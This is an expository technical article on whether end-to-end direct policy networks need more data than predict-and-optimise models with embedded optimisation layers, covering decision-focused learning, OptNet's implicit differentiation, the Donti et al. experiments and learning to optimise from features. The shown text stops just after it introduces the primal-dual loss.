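# End-to-end policy networks and optimisation layers: which needs more data on constrained decisions, and why

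## Two ways to turn data into a decision that obeys constraints

Contextual optimisation is the study of decisions that must obey fixed constraints and whose outcome depends on something nobody can observe until later. For example, a grid operator schedules generators a day before the demand for electricity arrives, a retailer orders summer stock in spring, and a driver picks a route across a city without knowing where the traffic jams will be. Weather, time of day and past sales all carry information about these unknowns, and there is usually a record of how earlier cases turned out.

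Software can use that record in two ways. A predict-and-optimise model estimates the missing numbers and passes them to an optimiser, a program that searches the permitted decisions for the cheapest one. A direct policy network is a neural network that maps the observed data straight to a decision without an optimiser.

The second design has a reputation for needing more data. Donti, Amos and Kolter (2017), in *Task-based End-to-end Model Learning in Stochastic Optimization*, called such networks "often very data-inefficient" because a network without an underlying model must be flexible enough to describe complicated policies by itself. That sounds right, but checking it takes some care because several of the words involved have more than one meaning.

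### The setting

*A survey of contextual optimization methods for decision making under uncertainty* (Sadana, Chenreddy and colleagues, 2023) uses x for the features, which are everything the decision-maker can observe beforehand, y for the unknown quantity, and z for the decision. The feasible set Z contains every decision that satisfies the constraints. The decision-maker sees x, picks some z from Z, then learns y and incurs a cost c(z, y). A policy is any rule that turns x into z. The best policy picks, for each x, the feasible decision with the lowest average cost over the possible values of y given that x. The decision-maker can't compute this policy directly, because how x and y vary together is unknown, and has only n past pairs of x and y.

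This setup assumes that the feasible set is known and only the cost is uncertain. Mandi, Kotary and colleagues (2023) report in *Decision-Focused Learning* that almost all the work they survey makes the same assumption. If the constraints also depended on y, a wrong prediction could produce an impossible decision, and the learning problem would also need a rule for repairing it.

The task loss is the real cost c(z, y) of a decision z once y is known. Regret is that cost minus the cost of the best feasible decision in hindsight, so it is never negative. Even the best policy usually has some regret on average, since x rarely determines y completely. When the record contains the full y, training to minimise either measure selects the same model because, as Liu (2026) points out in *Decision-Focused Learning*, the hindsight term doesn't depend on the model.

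### Three pipelines

The oldest way to build a predict-and-optimise model is two-stage training. The first stage fits a predictor of y from x by minimising an ordinary measure of prediction error, such as the squared error. In the second, the optimiser uses the prediction for each new case to choose a decision. If the cost is linear in y, the predictor only needs to estimate the average of y given x to find the best decision, because the average cost of a decision equals its cost at the average y.

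This procedure would be optimal with a perfect predictor, but real predictors make errors, and errors of the same size can have very different consequences. *Combinatorial Optimization Augmented Machine Learning* (Schiffer, Hoppe and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a delivery company that forecasts customer demand. Underestimating demand by 5% may overfill a truck and force the company to send a second vehicle, while overestimating it by 5% wastes a little space, even though the squared error is the same in both cases.

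Liu gives an example in which a model that fits the data better leads to worse decisions. Drivers choose between two routes, one that always costs 1 and one whose cost varies with a feature x that describes weather and travel conditions. The second route's expected cost crosses 1 near x = 1, so the right choice changes there. A least-squares line through all the data crosses 1 at x = 4, so drivers who rely on it take the wrong route whenever x lies between 1 and 4. Another line crosses near x = 1, as it should, even though it fits visibly worse and has a lower R² (the share of the variation that a line accounts for).

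Decision-focused training addresses this mismatch by changing how the predictor is fitted. The model still consists of a predictor and an optimiser, and it works the same way once it is in use. At each training step, the predictor produces an estimate, the optimiser turns the estimate into a decision, and the algorithm computes what that decision would have cost under the y that occurred. The algorithm then adjusts the predictor to lower that cost, which requires some way of passing gradients back through the optimiser. This training takes more computation because, as Sadana and colleagues note, the optimiser has to solve a problem for every training example.

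The direct policy network outputs a decision without first predicting y. It can be trained to minimise the task loss on past cases, or to imitate the solutions an optimiser finds for those cases in hindsight, when y is already known. *A Practical End-to-End Inventory Management Model with Deep Learning* uses imitation, training a network to reproduce the replenishment amounts that dynamic programming gives for historical demand and delivery times. With imitation, the optimiser is needed only to produce training labels. The trained network is fast because it handles new cases without running the optimiser.

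| | Two-stage training | Decision-focused training | Direct policy network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Output of the learned part | Prediction of y | Prediction of y | Decision z |
| What training minimises | Prediction error | Task loss or regret | Task loss, or distance from good past decisions |
| Optimiser during training | Not needed | Runs for every example | Not needed, or runs beforehand to make labels |
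| Optimiser in use | Yes | Yes | No |
| Source of feasibility | The optimiser | The optimiser | Training alone, unless the designer adds something |

The bottom row covers several designs. In *End-to-End Learning for Stochastic Optimization*, Rychener, Kuhn and Sutter (2023) distinguish three ways to finish a network that outputs decisions. The first is to leave it as an ordinary network. The second is to add a constraint-aware layer, which forces the output into the feasible set without optimising anything about the task. The softmax function, for example, turns any list of numbers into positive shares that add up to one, which suits a portfolio. The third is to add an optimisation layer, which outputs the solution to an optimisation problem set by the earlier layers. The constraint-aware layer falls between the other two because it builds in some of the structure and the network learns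 the rest.

The literature uses "end-to-end" for both decision-focused training and direct policy networks. Donti and colleagues apply it to a predict-and-optimise model, as does *Predict-Then-Optimize by Proxy* (2023). The inventory network just described has the term in its title but contains no optimiser. Neither does the network in *A Universal End-to-End Approach to Portfolio Optimization via Deep Learning* (2021), which computes portfolio weights directly. Liu lists "end-to-end learning" as a name for decision-focused learning, then uses "end-to-end prediction" for methods that bypass the optimiser. Rychener and colleagues notice the confusion and follow Donti's usage, in which a model is end-to-end if its training minimises the task loss. Here the term has roughly that meaning and is used when the whole model is trained on the final outcome, whether or not it contains an optimiser.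 Where the absence of an optimiser matters, the model is called a "direct policy network".

### Choosing three projects out of ten

Suppose a foundation has ten proposals and money for exactly three. Each proposal has four numbers: its budget, its team size, the applicants' track record and a referee's grade. The features x are therefore forty numbers. The unknown y lists what each of the ten projects will turn out to be worth, and z is a list of ten zeros and ones with exactly three ones. The cost is minus the total worth of the chosen projects. This kind of problem is called top-k selection, and Liu counts it among the usual applications of linear decision models.

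The structured model has a scoring function that estimates a project's worth from its four numbers. It scores all ten projects, sorts them by score and takes the top three. The problem needs no other optimisation. The model learns only the scoring function, which could be as simple as four weights.

Say the projects are worth 9, 8, 7, 6, 5, 4, 3, 2, 1 and 0, so that the best three bring in 24. A scoring function that overrates every project by 5 points has a mean squared error of 25 but a regret of zero, because the ranking stays the same. Another scoring function scores nine projects exactly right but gives the fourth, which is worth 6, a score of 7.5. Its mean squared error is 0.225, but it ranks the fourth project above the third, so the foundation collects 23 and the regret is 1.

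The direct network takes in forty numbers and has ten outputs, one per project. Like the scoring function, it has to learn which projects are good, but it also has to learn that the answer contains exactly three ones. Minimising the raw cost doesn't teach it this, because if every project is worth something, funding all ten has the lowest cost. So the designer either adds a penalty for funding more or fewer than three or trains the network on the correct choices from past rounds. In both cases, the network learns the rule only through examples and corrections. On an unfamiliar batch, the outputs might be 0.9, 0.8, 0.5, 0.5 and six small numbers, which doesn't settle which three projects to fund. Taking the three largest outputs would fix this, but that step is the whole of the optimisation in this problem, so the network would then contain an optimiser.

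The structured model also builds in an assumption unrelated to the constraint, that one scoring function serves all ten positions in the list. Whatever the model learns from project 2 therefore also applies to project 7. A plain network with forty separate inputs has no such sharing, though a designer can add it without adding an optimiser. If the structured model performs better in an experiment, the sharing may explain part of the difference.

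### Inductive bias and sample complexity

Both assumptions are inductive biases, meaning they are built into the model before it is trained. Ten past funding rounds are compatible with a vast number of rules for the eleventh, and the inductive bias determines which of them the model learns. Wilson (2025), in *Deep Learning is Not So Mysterious or Different*, explains that a strong bias reduces the data needed because, with fewer candidate rules to begin with, each example rules out a larger share of those that remain.

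Wilson also argues that a bias can be soft, preferring some rules while keeping all of them available. A hard bias excludes some rules altogether, as sorting excludes every answer with four projects. In one illustration, Wilson fits polynomials to data sets of various sizes generated from three curves. For every curve and data size, a fifteenth-order polynomial with a penalty that grows with the order of each term did at least as well as both a second-order polynomial and an unpenalised fifteenth-order one. A direct policy network also has soft biases, which come from its architecture and training. Sadana and colleagues say only that each choice of pipeline, predictor and loss has its own inductive bias, and that it is unclear in advance which combination will perform best.

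Sample complexity puts a number on the saving. It is the number of training examples that a learning method needs in order to reach a given accuracy with a given probability. A standard bound, which Wilson states in a more general form, shows what it depends on. Let there be N candidate rules, and let the loss of each lie between 0 and 1. Then, with probability at least 1 − δ, the true average loss of every rule exceeds its average loss on the n examples by no more than

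√( (ln N + ln(1/δ)) / 2n ).

For a gap of at most 0.1 with 95% probability, about 500 examples are enough for a thousand candidates, and about 840 for a million. Halving the permitted gap quadruples both figures. The same formula covers a soft bias. A rule that holds a thousandth of the model's initial preference is treated as one of a thousand candidates, however many others the model allows. The bound gives a sufficient number of examples, but a method can need far fewer. This is true of most theory about sample complexity, so a larger bound for one design doesn't prove that the design needs more data.

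### The claim

Bottou and Bousquet, in *The Tradeoffs of Large Scale Learning*, split the gap between a learned rule and the best possible policy into three parts. Approximation error is what the model cannot represent under any setting of its parameters. In the funding example, a scoring function with four weights cannot express that a large team helps only when the budget is large. Estimation error comes from having too little data. If the referee's grades matched the outcomes by luck in the few rounds on record, the model will give the grade too much weight. Optimisation error arises when the training algorithm stops at parameters that are not the best even for the examples at hand. "Optimisation" here refers to training, not to the optimiser inside a model. Decision-focused training is exposed to this third error because a small change in the scores usually leaves the top three unchanged,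 which gives the algorithm no signal for adjusting the parameters. *Error Analysis of Deep Learning* (Jiao, Wu and colleagues, 2026) still organises the theory of deep networks around these three parts, but calls the second "statistical error".

A larger family of rules has a lower approximation error and a higher estimation error. Bottou and Bousquet add that when examples are scarce and computing time is plentiful, training can continue until the optimisation error is negligible, which leaves only the trade-off between approximation and estimation error. If examples are plentiful but computing time is scarce, the speed of the training algorithm also matters.

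A direct policy network can in principle represent what the optimiser does, so the claim about data cannot be about approximation error. A large enough neural network can approximate any continuous function as closely as one likes, and Rychener and colleagues show that this property carries over to networks that end in a projection or an optimisation layer, provided that the layer responds smoothly enough to its inputs. Choosing the top three projects is not continuous, because the decision jumps when the third and fourth change places, but a large network can still follow the rule everywhere except in a thin band around the ties. These results guarantee that a suitable network exists. They don't establish how many examples it takes to find one or, in their classical form, as Jiao and colleagues note, how large it must be.

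The claim is that if a direct policy network and a predict-and-optimise model are trained on the same n past pairs of x and y from one decision problem, the direct network will have higher average regret on new cases. Equivalently, it needs a larger n to reach the same regret, because it has to learn from examples the constraints and objective that the optimiser already contains. This assumes that the optimiser contains the right ones. If the foundation's real objective were something other than total worth, the structured model could have an approximation error that no amount of data would remove. The claim also assumes that n is small enough for estimation error to matter, since a network that has seen enough funding rounds will have learned the number three. Donti and colleagues qualify the claim with "often", and in that sentence they don't say how large the data set or the gap is.

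## The case for building the optimiser into the model

Donti and colleagues made their remark about data while comparing their own method, decision-focused training, with two others. The first was two-stage training, which they expected to do badly whenever the real distribution of y lies outside the family that the predictor can express. The second was the direct policy network, which they called "model-free" because it contains no model of y.

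They give their reason for expecting direct networks to need more data in half a sentence. With the missing steps filled in, the argument runs as follows:

1. The best policy combines two functions. One turns the features x into a probability distribution for the unknown y, and the other turns that distribution into the cheapest feasible decision.
2. The designer already knows the second function, since it follows from the costs and the constraints.
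3. A predict-and-optimise model only has to learn the first function. A direct policy network has to learn the two combined, which takes a richer family of candidate functions.
4. Learning from a richer family takes more examples.
5. Therefore a direct policy network needs more examples to make equally good decisions.

The fourth step is the trade-off between approximation and estimation error, where even a little extra flexibility in the model can make results worse. *Deep Learning for Perishable Inventory Systems with Human Knowledge* (2026) compared a fixed balancing coefficient with a tuned one in an ordering rule for goods that spoil. Tuning helped on synthetic data but made results worse in most settings on real data, probably because of overfitting.

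The third step is more open to doubt. It assumes that the two functions combined are harder to learn than the first alone, which needn't be true, since an optimiser may ignore most of the detail in a distribution. For example, a shop that can order either one crate or two only has to know whether demand will probably be above or below a threshold.

Donti and colleagues compare the two approaches to a choice in reinforcement learning, where an agent can either learn how its environment behaves and plan accordingly, or adjust its behaviour directly by trial and error. Kolter made a stronger claim in the project's final report, the Air Force Research Laboratory's *Adaptive Decision Making Using Probabilistic Programming and Stochastic Optimization* (2018). He wrote that direct models typically need "much more data" and are hard to interpret, and he thought operators were unlikely to adopt them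 soon for their most critical decisions.

### A forerunner and a parallel proposal

The idea of training a forecast through the procedure that uses it was already twenty years old. In *Using a Financial Training Criterion Rather than a Prediction Criterion*, a working paper on research first published in 1997, Bengio (1998) described a system that divided money between 35 Canadian stocks and cash every month. A small neural network gave each stock a desirability score, and a trading module turned the scores and the current holdings into new portfolio weights.

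Bengio noted that a network could output the portfolio weights directly but chose to build in some financial knowledge instead. The trading module favoured stocks with high scores, spread the money over several of them and avoided unnecessary trades, since each purchase or sale cost 1% of its value. Bengio expected training on profit to beat training on forecast accuracy because financial data are scarce and noisy. He had 123 months of data and used a single network with about three hidden units for all the stocks.

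Over six test years, holding an equal share of every stock returned 6.8% a year. The network trained to predict returns earned 9.7% on average over ten runs, and the one trained for profit together with its trading module earned 14.2%. These results favour training on the task loss, but they don't show that building in the trading module saved any data, because Bengio didn't test a network that outputs the weights directly. The module was also a fixed set of rules with nine adjustable parameters, not an optimiser.

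Elmachtoub and Grigas (2017), in *Smart "Predict, then Optimize"*, worked on the problem at the same time as Donti and colleagues. They considered costs that are linear in the unknown quantities, such as the duration of a route, which is the sum of the travel times along it. They proposed fitting the predictor to minimise regret, but regret jumps whenever the chosen decision changes, so they derived a convex surrogate loss.

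An earlier method had learned order quantities directly from data for the newsvendor problem, in which a seller must choose a stock level before seeing demand. Elmachtoub and Grigas thought it unclear how to use such a method under constraints, because the predicted decision might violate them. A constraint-aware layer would remove that objection, but the argument about data would still apply to whatever the network had to learn about the objective.

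### Passing a gradient through an optimiser

In decision-focused training, the gradient measures how the task loss responds to a small change in a parameter of the predictor. It is the product of three factors: how the prediction changes with the parameter, how the decision changes with the prediction, and how the loss changes with the decision. The first and third come from ordinary calculus, but the second is harder to obtain because the optimiser finds the decision by search, and there is usually no formula for the result.

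Unrolling differentiates every step of the search in turn. This makes the network much larger and is awkward when the search repeatedly projects its intermediate results back into the feasible set. *OptNet* (Amos and Kolter, 2017) instead computes the derivatives from properties of the solution, without using the search steps that produced it.

Their layer solves a quadratic program, which has a quadratic objective and linear constraints:

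minimise ½zᵀQz + qᵀz subject to Az = b and Gz ≤ h.

The earlier layers of the network can supply any of these matrices and vectors. An OptNet layer can even learn its constraints from examples, as Amos and Kolter showed on small Sudoku puzzles, but in the decision problems considered here the designer supplies them. If the objective curves upwards in every direction, there is exactly one best z. It satisfies the Karush–Kuhn–Tucker (KKT) conditions, which include three sets of equations:

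Qz + q + Aᵀν + Gᵀλ = 0

Az − b = 0

λᵢ(Gz − h)ᵢ = 0 for every inequality i.

The entries of λ and ν are Lagrange multipliers, one for each constraint. The multiplier of an inequality is the rate at which the lowest attainable objective value would fall if the limit were loosened slightly. The first equation requires the gradient of the objective and the constraint gradients, weighted by their multipliers, to sum to zero. The third sets the multiplier to zero for any limit that the solution doesn't reach. The remaining conditions keep z within the limits and the entries of λ nonnegative.

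Now suppose that the predictor's output changes q slightly. The best decision moves, but it must satisfy the same equations in its new position, so the changes in the terms have to cancel. Differentiating the equations gives

Q dz + Aᵀdν + Gᵀdλ = −dq

A dz = 0

λᵢ(G dz)ᵢ + (Gz − h)ᵢ dλᵢ = 0 for every i.

This is implicit differentiation. The solver has found z, λ and ν, so the only unknowns are the changes dz, dλ and dν, and the equations are linear in them. Solving for dz, given a change in each entry of q, yields the Jacobian, the table of derivatives of every part of the decision with respect to every entry of q.

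The method is easy to follow in a problem with one variable. Let θ be the prediction, and let the optimiser

minimise z²/2 − θz subject to z ≤ 1.

Without the limit the best z would be θ itself. One can think of z as the output of a machine with a capacity of 1, and of θ as the predicted demand. With the limit, the solution is z = min(θ, 1). The KKT equations become z − θ + λ = 0 and λ(z − 1) = 0, and differentiating them gives

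dz + dλ = dθ

λ dz + (z − 1) dλ = 0.

At θ = 0.4, the solution is z = 0.4 and the limit's multiplier λ is 0. The second equation reduces to −0.6 dλ = 0, so dλ = 0. The first equation then gives dz = dθ, so the derivative of the decision is 1, as it is everywhere below the bound. At θ = 1.5, z is 1 and λ is 0.5. The second equation reduces to 0.5 dz = 0, so the derivative is 0.

At θ = 1, both λ and z − 1 are zero, so the second equation disappears and the derivative is no longer unique. Amos and Kolter proved that such points form a set of measure zero if the objective curves upwards in every direction and no equality constraint is redundant. An input drawn at random from a continuous range therefore has zero probability of being such a point.

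The zero derivative above the bound matters more in training. Suppose the real demand is 0.5 and the task loss is (z − 0.5)²/2. A prediction of 0.8 gives z = 0.8, where the loss rises at a rate of 0.3 as z increases. Multiplying this by the layer's derivative, which is 1, gives a gradient of 0.3, so training correctly lowers the prediction. A prediction of 1.5 is further off and gives a worse decision, z = 1, where the loss rises at a rate of 0.5. But the layer's derivative is now 0, so the gradient is zero and the example does not change the predictor.

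*You Shall Pass* (2023) proves a general version of this. Each constraint that the solution touches removes a direction in which it can move, so enough of them can make the gradient vanish completely. Rychener and colleagues found a related problem in economic dispatch, where an operator plans generation around uncertain wind power. Their networks with optimisation layers often failed to train, which they attributed to the way these layers project gradients. Networks with constraint-aware layers did best among the neural methods, but with new data every ten minutes, assuming that wind power would stay at its last observed level worked even better.

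This is the optimisation error in the three-part split of error, and it is not part of the argument about data. A predict-and-optimise model may need fewer examples in principle but still do worse because training gets stuck. For discrete choices, such as choosing the three projects out of ten, designers therefore use surrogate losses.

Optimisation layers are also slow to compute. The time needed to solve a quadratic program exactly grows with the cube of its size, compared with the square for an ordinary layer, and in 2017 Amos and Kolter found layers with more than about 1,000 variables impractical. Their solver did make training much faster. It handled a batch of 128 problems, each with 100 variables and 100 inequalities, in 0.18 seconds on average, against 4.7 seconds for the commercial solver Gurobi. Computing the gradients then took almost no extra time, because the solver had already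 done the slow part of the matrix calculation. Even so, *Efficient End-to-End Learning for Decision-Making* (2025) reports that a learned approximation to the optimiser trained ten times faster than OptNet on an inventory problem with several products.

Donti and colleagues extended the method to objectives that aren't quadratic. Their solver replaces the objective with a quadratic approximation, solves the resulting problem, builds a new approximation around the solution and repeats until the solution stops changing. It then computes the derivatives from the last approximation.

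### What an optimisation layer adds to a network

Amos and Kolter also give a reason to think that the third step of the argument often holds. They prove that an optimisation layer can exactly compute some functions that a network with one hidden layer cannot. Even to approximate these functions, such a network may need a number of units that is exponential in the number of parameters in the optimisation layer. Their example is the maximum of three linear functions, which an optimiser can find as the smallest number that is at least as large as all three.

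The theorem is weaker evidence against direct networks than it looks, because it applies only to those with a single hidden layer. A network with two hidden layers can compute the largest of three numbers exactly, by comparing two of them and then comparing the larger with the third. The theorem also concerns the size of a network, not the number of examples needed to train it.

Amos and Kolter got more direct evidence from an experiment on removing noise from signals that stay constant for a while and then jump. Total variation denoising, a standard method, solves an optimisation problem to find a signal close to the noisy one but with few jumps. They compared it with an ordinary fully connected network and with two optimisation layers that could adjust the problem's measure of jumps. One layer started from random settings and the other from the standard method.

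| Method | Mean squared error in training | Mean squared error in testing |
|---|---|---|
| Fully connected network | 18.5 | 29.8 |
| Optimisation layer, random start | 52.9 | 53.3 |
| Total variation denoising | 16.3 | 16.5 |
| Optimisation layer, started from total variation | 13.8 | 14.4 |

The ordinary network shows the weakness the argument predicts. It came fairly close to the standard method on the training signals but did much worse on new ones, while the other three methods had almost the same error on both. However, the layer that had to find its own optimisation problem (second row) came last, even on the training signals, so an optimiser was only useful when it began with roughly the right problem. The experiment used one size of training set, so it can't show how many more signals the ordinary network would have needed.

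### Ordering stock

Donti and colleagues varied the amount of data in their first experiment, in which a company orders z units of a product before it knows the demand y. The order costs 10z + z², a shortage of s units costs another 30s + 7s², and an excess of e units costs another 10e + e². Ordering 5 units when customers want 10 costs 400 in total, while ordering 10 when they want 5 costs 275.

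The researchers generated synthetic data by drawing random features for each case, which determined the probability of each demand level on a fixed list. In the linear version, each demand level has a score that is a linear function of the features, and a higher score means a higher probability. In the nonlinear version, the scores are squared before they are converted to probabilities.

They compared four methods. The first gave the optimiser the true probabilities, which no learner could improve on. The second was two-stage training with a predictor fitted by maximum likelihood, the third was decision-focused training, and the fourth was a direct policy network. Each learned method had a linear version and a nonlinear version with two hidden layers of 200 units. They trained on up to 10,000 examples, measured the average cost on 1,000 new cases, and ran everything ten times.

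| Real demand | Learned functions | Can the predictor match the real probabilities? | Can the direct policy match the best policy? | Cheapest learned method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | Linear | Yes | No | Two-stage |
| Linear | Nonlinear | Closely | Closely | Decision-focused |
| Nonlinear | Linear | No | No | Decision-focused |
| Nonlinear | Nonlinear | Closely | Closely | Decision-focused |

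When the real demand was linear, two-stage training with a linear predictor performed best, as expected, since the model had exactly the right form. With a nonlinear predictor, two-stage training needed more data before its performance stabilised, and it made costly errors on smaller training sets. Decision-focused training did about equally well with either predictor. Its costs were also substantially lower than the direct policy network's, and Donti and colleagues concluded from this that learning "through" a reasonable model is more data-efficient.

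When the real demand was nonlinear, the linear two-stage model and the linear direct policy both did very badly. The linear decision-focused model did much better than either, even though its predictor also had the wrong form. All the methods improved when they used nonlinear functions, and decision-focused training still did best.

Only the second and fourth rows are a fair test of the claim about data. In the first and third, the direct policy has to make the order a linear function of the features. The best order is nonlinear even when the demand scores are linear, because turning scores into probabilities and probabilities into an order are both nonlinear operations. The linear policy therefore does worse because of approximation error, which more examples wouldn't remove. In the second and fourth rows, the direct network was flexible enough but still did worse on training sets of up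 to 10,000 examples. Donti and colleagues don't estimate how many it would have needed to catch up.

The experiment also barely tests constraints, since the decision is a single number that only has to be non-negative. This makes the result easier to interpret in one way, because the direct network can't have done worse by breaking complicated rules. Unlike the optimiser, it didn't have the costs built in. But the claim is about constrained decisions, so the second experiment is more relevant.

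### Scheduling generators

In that experiment, a grid operator decides how much electricity to generate in each of the next 24 hours. The penalty is 50 per unit of shortage and 0.5 per unit of excess, plus a quadratic term for any mismatch with demand. Generators can't change their output quickly, so a ramp constraint limits the change between neighbouring hours to 0.4. The features include the previous day's demand and temperatures, the next day's temperature forecast and the time of year. Donti and colleagues trained on seven years of real data, or roughly 2,550 days, and tested on the following 1.75 years.

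Donti and colleagues first trained a neural network to forecast demand by minimising squared error, then adjusted it with decision-focused training. The adjusted network's forecasts were less accurate, but its task loss over ten runs was 38.6% lower than that of the network trained for accuracy alone. The researchers also tried a simpler method that periodically gave more weight to the training examples with the highest task loss. Its results varied a great deal between runs, and decision-focused training beat it by 8.6%. All three models passed their forecasts to the same optimiser, so these results support decision-focused training over other ways of fitting a forecast but don't show how it compares with direct policy networks.

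The researchers trained a direct policy network on this task but left it out of the figure because it couldn't learn the ramp constraints well enough. According to the Air Force Research Laboratory's report, the network produced infeasible schedules. It did badly even when the researchers ignored the violations, which suggests that a layer enforcing the ramp limits wouldn't have made it perform well. They published no numbers for either failure and didn't describe what they had tried.

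If the direct network was trained from scratch, its failure may be partly due to a worse starting point. The forecasting network had a shortcut from its inputs to its outputs, initialised as a linear regression of demand, and was trained to forecast demand before it was trained on the task loss. A direct network could have been prepared the same way, since a good schedule resembles the demand forecast plus a safety margin.

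*End-to-End Stochastic Optimization with Energy-Based Model* (2022) put a number on this failure five years later. It reports that, even after extensive tuning, a direct policy network on the same scheduling task had two to three times the task loss of the two-stage baseline. This makes it less likely that Donti and colleagues had been careless. But the result again comes from one amount of data, so it doesn't show whether the network needs more years of records or would fail with any number of them. The task remains a benchmark for decision-focused methods, most recently in *Diffusion-DFL* (2025).

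### Charging a battery

In the third experiment, a battery owner plans a day of charging and discharging without knowing the electricity prices, subject to limits on the battery's capacity and speed. The owner wants to make money, keep the battery near half full so it remains available for other uses, and avoid the rapid charging that wears it out. Donti and colleagues trained on about five years of prices and tested on one year. They compared decision-focused training with two-stage training under four weightings of these aims, but did not include a direct policy network.

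Decision-focused training had a lower average loss than two-stage training each time, but the differences weren't statistically significant. Its results also varied less from run to run. Under one weighting, its average loss was 95.9 with a spread of 29.8, compared with 131 and 145 for two-stage training.

The paper's evidence on direct policy networks is one synthetic comparison without meaningful constraints and one failure, reported without numbers, on a constrained task. Donti, Amos and Kolter's code, *e2e-model-learning*, likewise lists a policy network for the inventory task but none for the grid or the battery. The abstract's claim that the method can outperform "purely black-box policy optimization approaches" is fair for the inventory problem, but the paper does not measure how much data the constraints save.

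### A reviewer's objection

Donti and colleagues wrote in their 2017 NeurIPS paper that direct policies need a rich family of functions. An anonymous reviewer pointed out that predict-and-optimise models need one too, and that these can also suffer from model bias, meaning systematic errors caused by a wrong model of y. A direct policy has no model of y, so it can't have this problem.

The best reply is in the third row of the inventory table, where no setting of the linear predictor could match the real probabilities, yet decision-focused training found one that led to fairly good orders. The predictor only had to lead the optimiser to good decisions, even if it couldn't describe demand accurately, much as a badly fitting line can still cross the threshold between two routes in the right place. In the grid experiment, Donti and colleagues also used a model that assumed forecast errors follow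 a normal distribution with constant variance. They knew this was false but accepted it because it kept the calculations simple.

The same row also shows that a policy can be biased even if it doesn't model y. The linear direct policy did as badly as the linear two-stage model because it was too simple for the task. Both designs have to trade richness against bias. In this experiment the optimiser made this trade-off much less severe, but nonlinear predictors still beat linear ones when the real demand was nonlinear.

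This reply covers only errors in the predictor. In all three experiments, the optimiser used the same costs and constraints that the researchers later scored the decisions with. If the optimiser's costs or constraints had been wrong, the structured model would have had a different kind of bias, which a direct network trained on the real costs would have avoided.

The reviewer's main concern was the lack of a convergence guarantee. Even if the predictor can represent the true distribution, decision-focused training may not find it. This is sometimes harmless. In the one-variable problem, every prediction above 1 leads to the same decision, so predicting 3 when the real demand is 2 doesn't affect the outcome. But the gradient is zero for all those predictions, so training can also leave a prediction above 1 when the real demand is 0.5. The reviewer raised the paper's score after reading the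 rebuttal but remained unconvinced that the method would be useful for nonconvex problems.

A model with a built-in optimiser adapts more easily to new constraints than to new costs. Decision-focused training ties the predictor to particular costs, so a forecast tuned for a grid where shortages are expensive may work poorly on one where they are cheap. If the ramp limit falls from 0.4 to 0.3, however, an engineer can change that number in the optimiser and every new schedule will respect it, though the forecasts may no longer be the best ones for the task. A direct policy network that learned the old limit from examples has to learn the new one from examples too, unless its designer made the limit an input and trained the network on many values.

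## The case for learning the decision directly

Putting an optimiser inside a model adds computation and engineering work. Decision-focused training on 10,000 examples, with 100 passes through the data, requires solving a million optimisation problems. Someone also has to derive gradients through the optimiser. The KKT derivation covers quadratic programs, but other kinds of problem need other derivations, and some have no useful one. The trained model must also run the optimiser for each new decision, which is awkward when decisions are due within milliseconds.

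A direct policy network avoids all of this. It also skips predicting y, which has no use of its own if only z matters. A driver needs one route, but a predict-and-optimise model has to estimate the travel time on every street to find it.

*Predict-Then-Optimize by Proxy* supports this case with experiments on three problems. *Learning Joint Models of Prediction and Optimization* (Kotary, Di Vito and colleagues, 2024) is a revised version with more baselines.

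### A network that imitates a solver

Their method comes from learning to optimise, a field in which researchers train a neural network to imitate a solver. The network takes in the numbers that define a problem, which correspond to y here, and outputs an approximate solution almost at once. It works only for a narrow family of similar problems, such as one power grid under different fuel prices. The approach is still current. *Deep Learning for Sequential Decision Making under Uncertainty* (2026), a tutorial, concentrates on networks trained on solved examples to map a problem directly to a decision.

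A network that imitates the optimiser consists of ordinary differentiable operations, so gradients pass through it without any special derivation. This suggests an easy way to speed up decision-focused training. One can train the network on known values of y, freeze it, substitute it for the optimiser and train the predictor through it.

On a portfolio problem, Kotary and colleagues found that models with a frozen imitation of an optimiser did much worse than models with an exact optimiser in the same place. Their average regret was between 115% and 154%, compared with less than 5% for the models with the exact optimiser.

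They blame input drift. The imitation is reliable only on inputs that resemble its training data, which were real values of y. During decision-focused training it receives predictions instead, and these change at every step. The task loss penalises bad decisions, not odd predictions, so nothing keeps the predictions realistic. This does no harm with an exact optimiser. If a scoring function overrates all ten projects by 5 points, the optimiser still picks the right three. But an imitation that was not trained on such high scores may output nonsense, and its gradients may then push the predictions even further from its training range.

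Rescaling the inputs didn't solve the problem. In the 2024 version, the researchers also trained the predictor for accuracy first, so that its outputs started close to real values. That reduced regret on the portfolio problem to 15–23%, still several times the regret with an exact optimiser.

*Efficient End-to-End Learning for Decision-Making* contains a theorem that helps to explain this. If a predictor is trained through an approximate optimiser and an exact one makes the final decisions, the extra cost compared with exact training is at most ε₁ + ε₂. The first term, ε₁, is the approximation's average error on the outputs of the best predictor, and ε₂ is its average error on the outputs of the predictor that training produced. The approximation's accuracy on real values of y therefore helps only if the predictions resemble those values. The second term is more dangerous because training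 selects the predictor with the lowest cost under the approximation, and an error in the approximation can make a bad predictor's cost look low.

ProjectNet, the approximation in the same paper, takes repeated gradient steps on the real objective, adds a learned correction to each and projects the result approximately back into the feasible set. On a version of the generator-scheduling task, its schedules cost less than 5% more than those from the method of Donti and colleagues, and a pass through the training data took 1.45 seconds instead of 5.33. Because ProjectNet has the objective and the constraints built in, it probably makes fewer errors on unfamiliar inputs than imitations that lack them.

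### Training on the features instead

Kotary and colleagues dealt with drift by training the predictor and the imitation together, so that each adapts to the other. Once they did this, nothing required the numbers passed between the two to be estimates of y. The pair had become a single network from x to z, in other words a direct policy network. They call the method "learning to optimize from features". It works as follows:

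1. Collect past pairs of x and y.
2. If the loss requires it, run a solver once on each y to find z*, the best decision in hindsight.
3. Feed x to the network, which outputs a decision ẑ.
4. Score ẑ by its cost under the recorded y or by its distance from z*, and add penalties for violated constraints.
5. Adjust the network to lower the score, and adjust the weights of the penalties from time to time.
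6. When the network is in use, repair any violations that remain.

The researchers borrowed their losses from learning to optimise. Write the inequality constraints as g(z) ≤ 0 and the equality constraints as h(z) = 0. The Lagrangian dual loss is

‖ẑ − z*‖² + λᵀ[g(ẑ)]₊ + μᵀh(ẑ).

The symbol [ ]₊ replaces negative numbers with zero, so an inequality adds no penalty while the decision satisfies it. The weights λ and μ correspond to the Lagrange multipliers in the KKT conditions. After each round of training, the algorithm updates them according to the average violation of each constraint, so the penalty for violating a constraint grows if the network keeps violating it.

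Suppose the network outputs 1.2 for the earlier machine with a capacity of 1, where the best decision is 1. With λ = 0, the loss rises at a rate of 0.4 as the output increases. If the average excess is 0.2 and the algorithm adds that to λ each round, the rate becomes 0.6 in the next round, then 0.8, and keeps rising until the output falls.

The primal-dual loss doesn't need z*, and so needs no solver during training:

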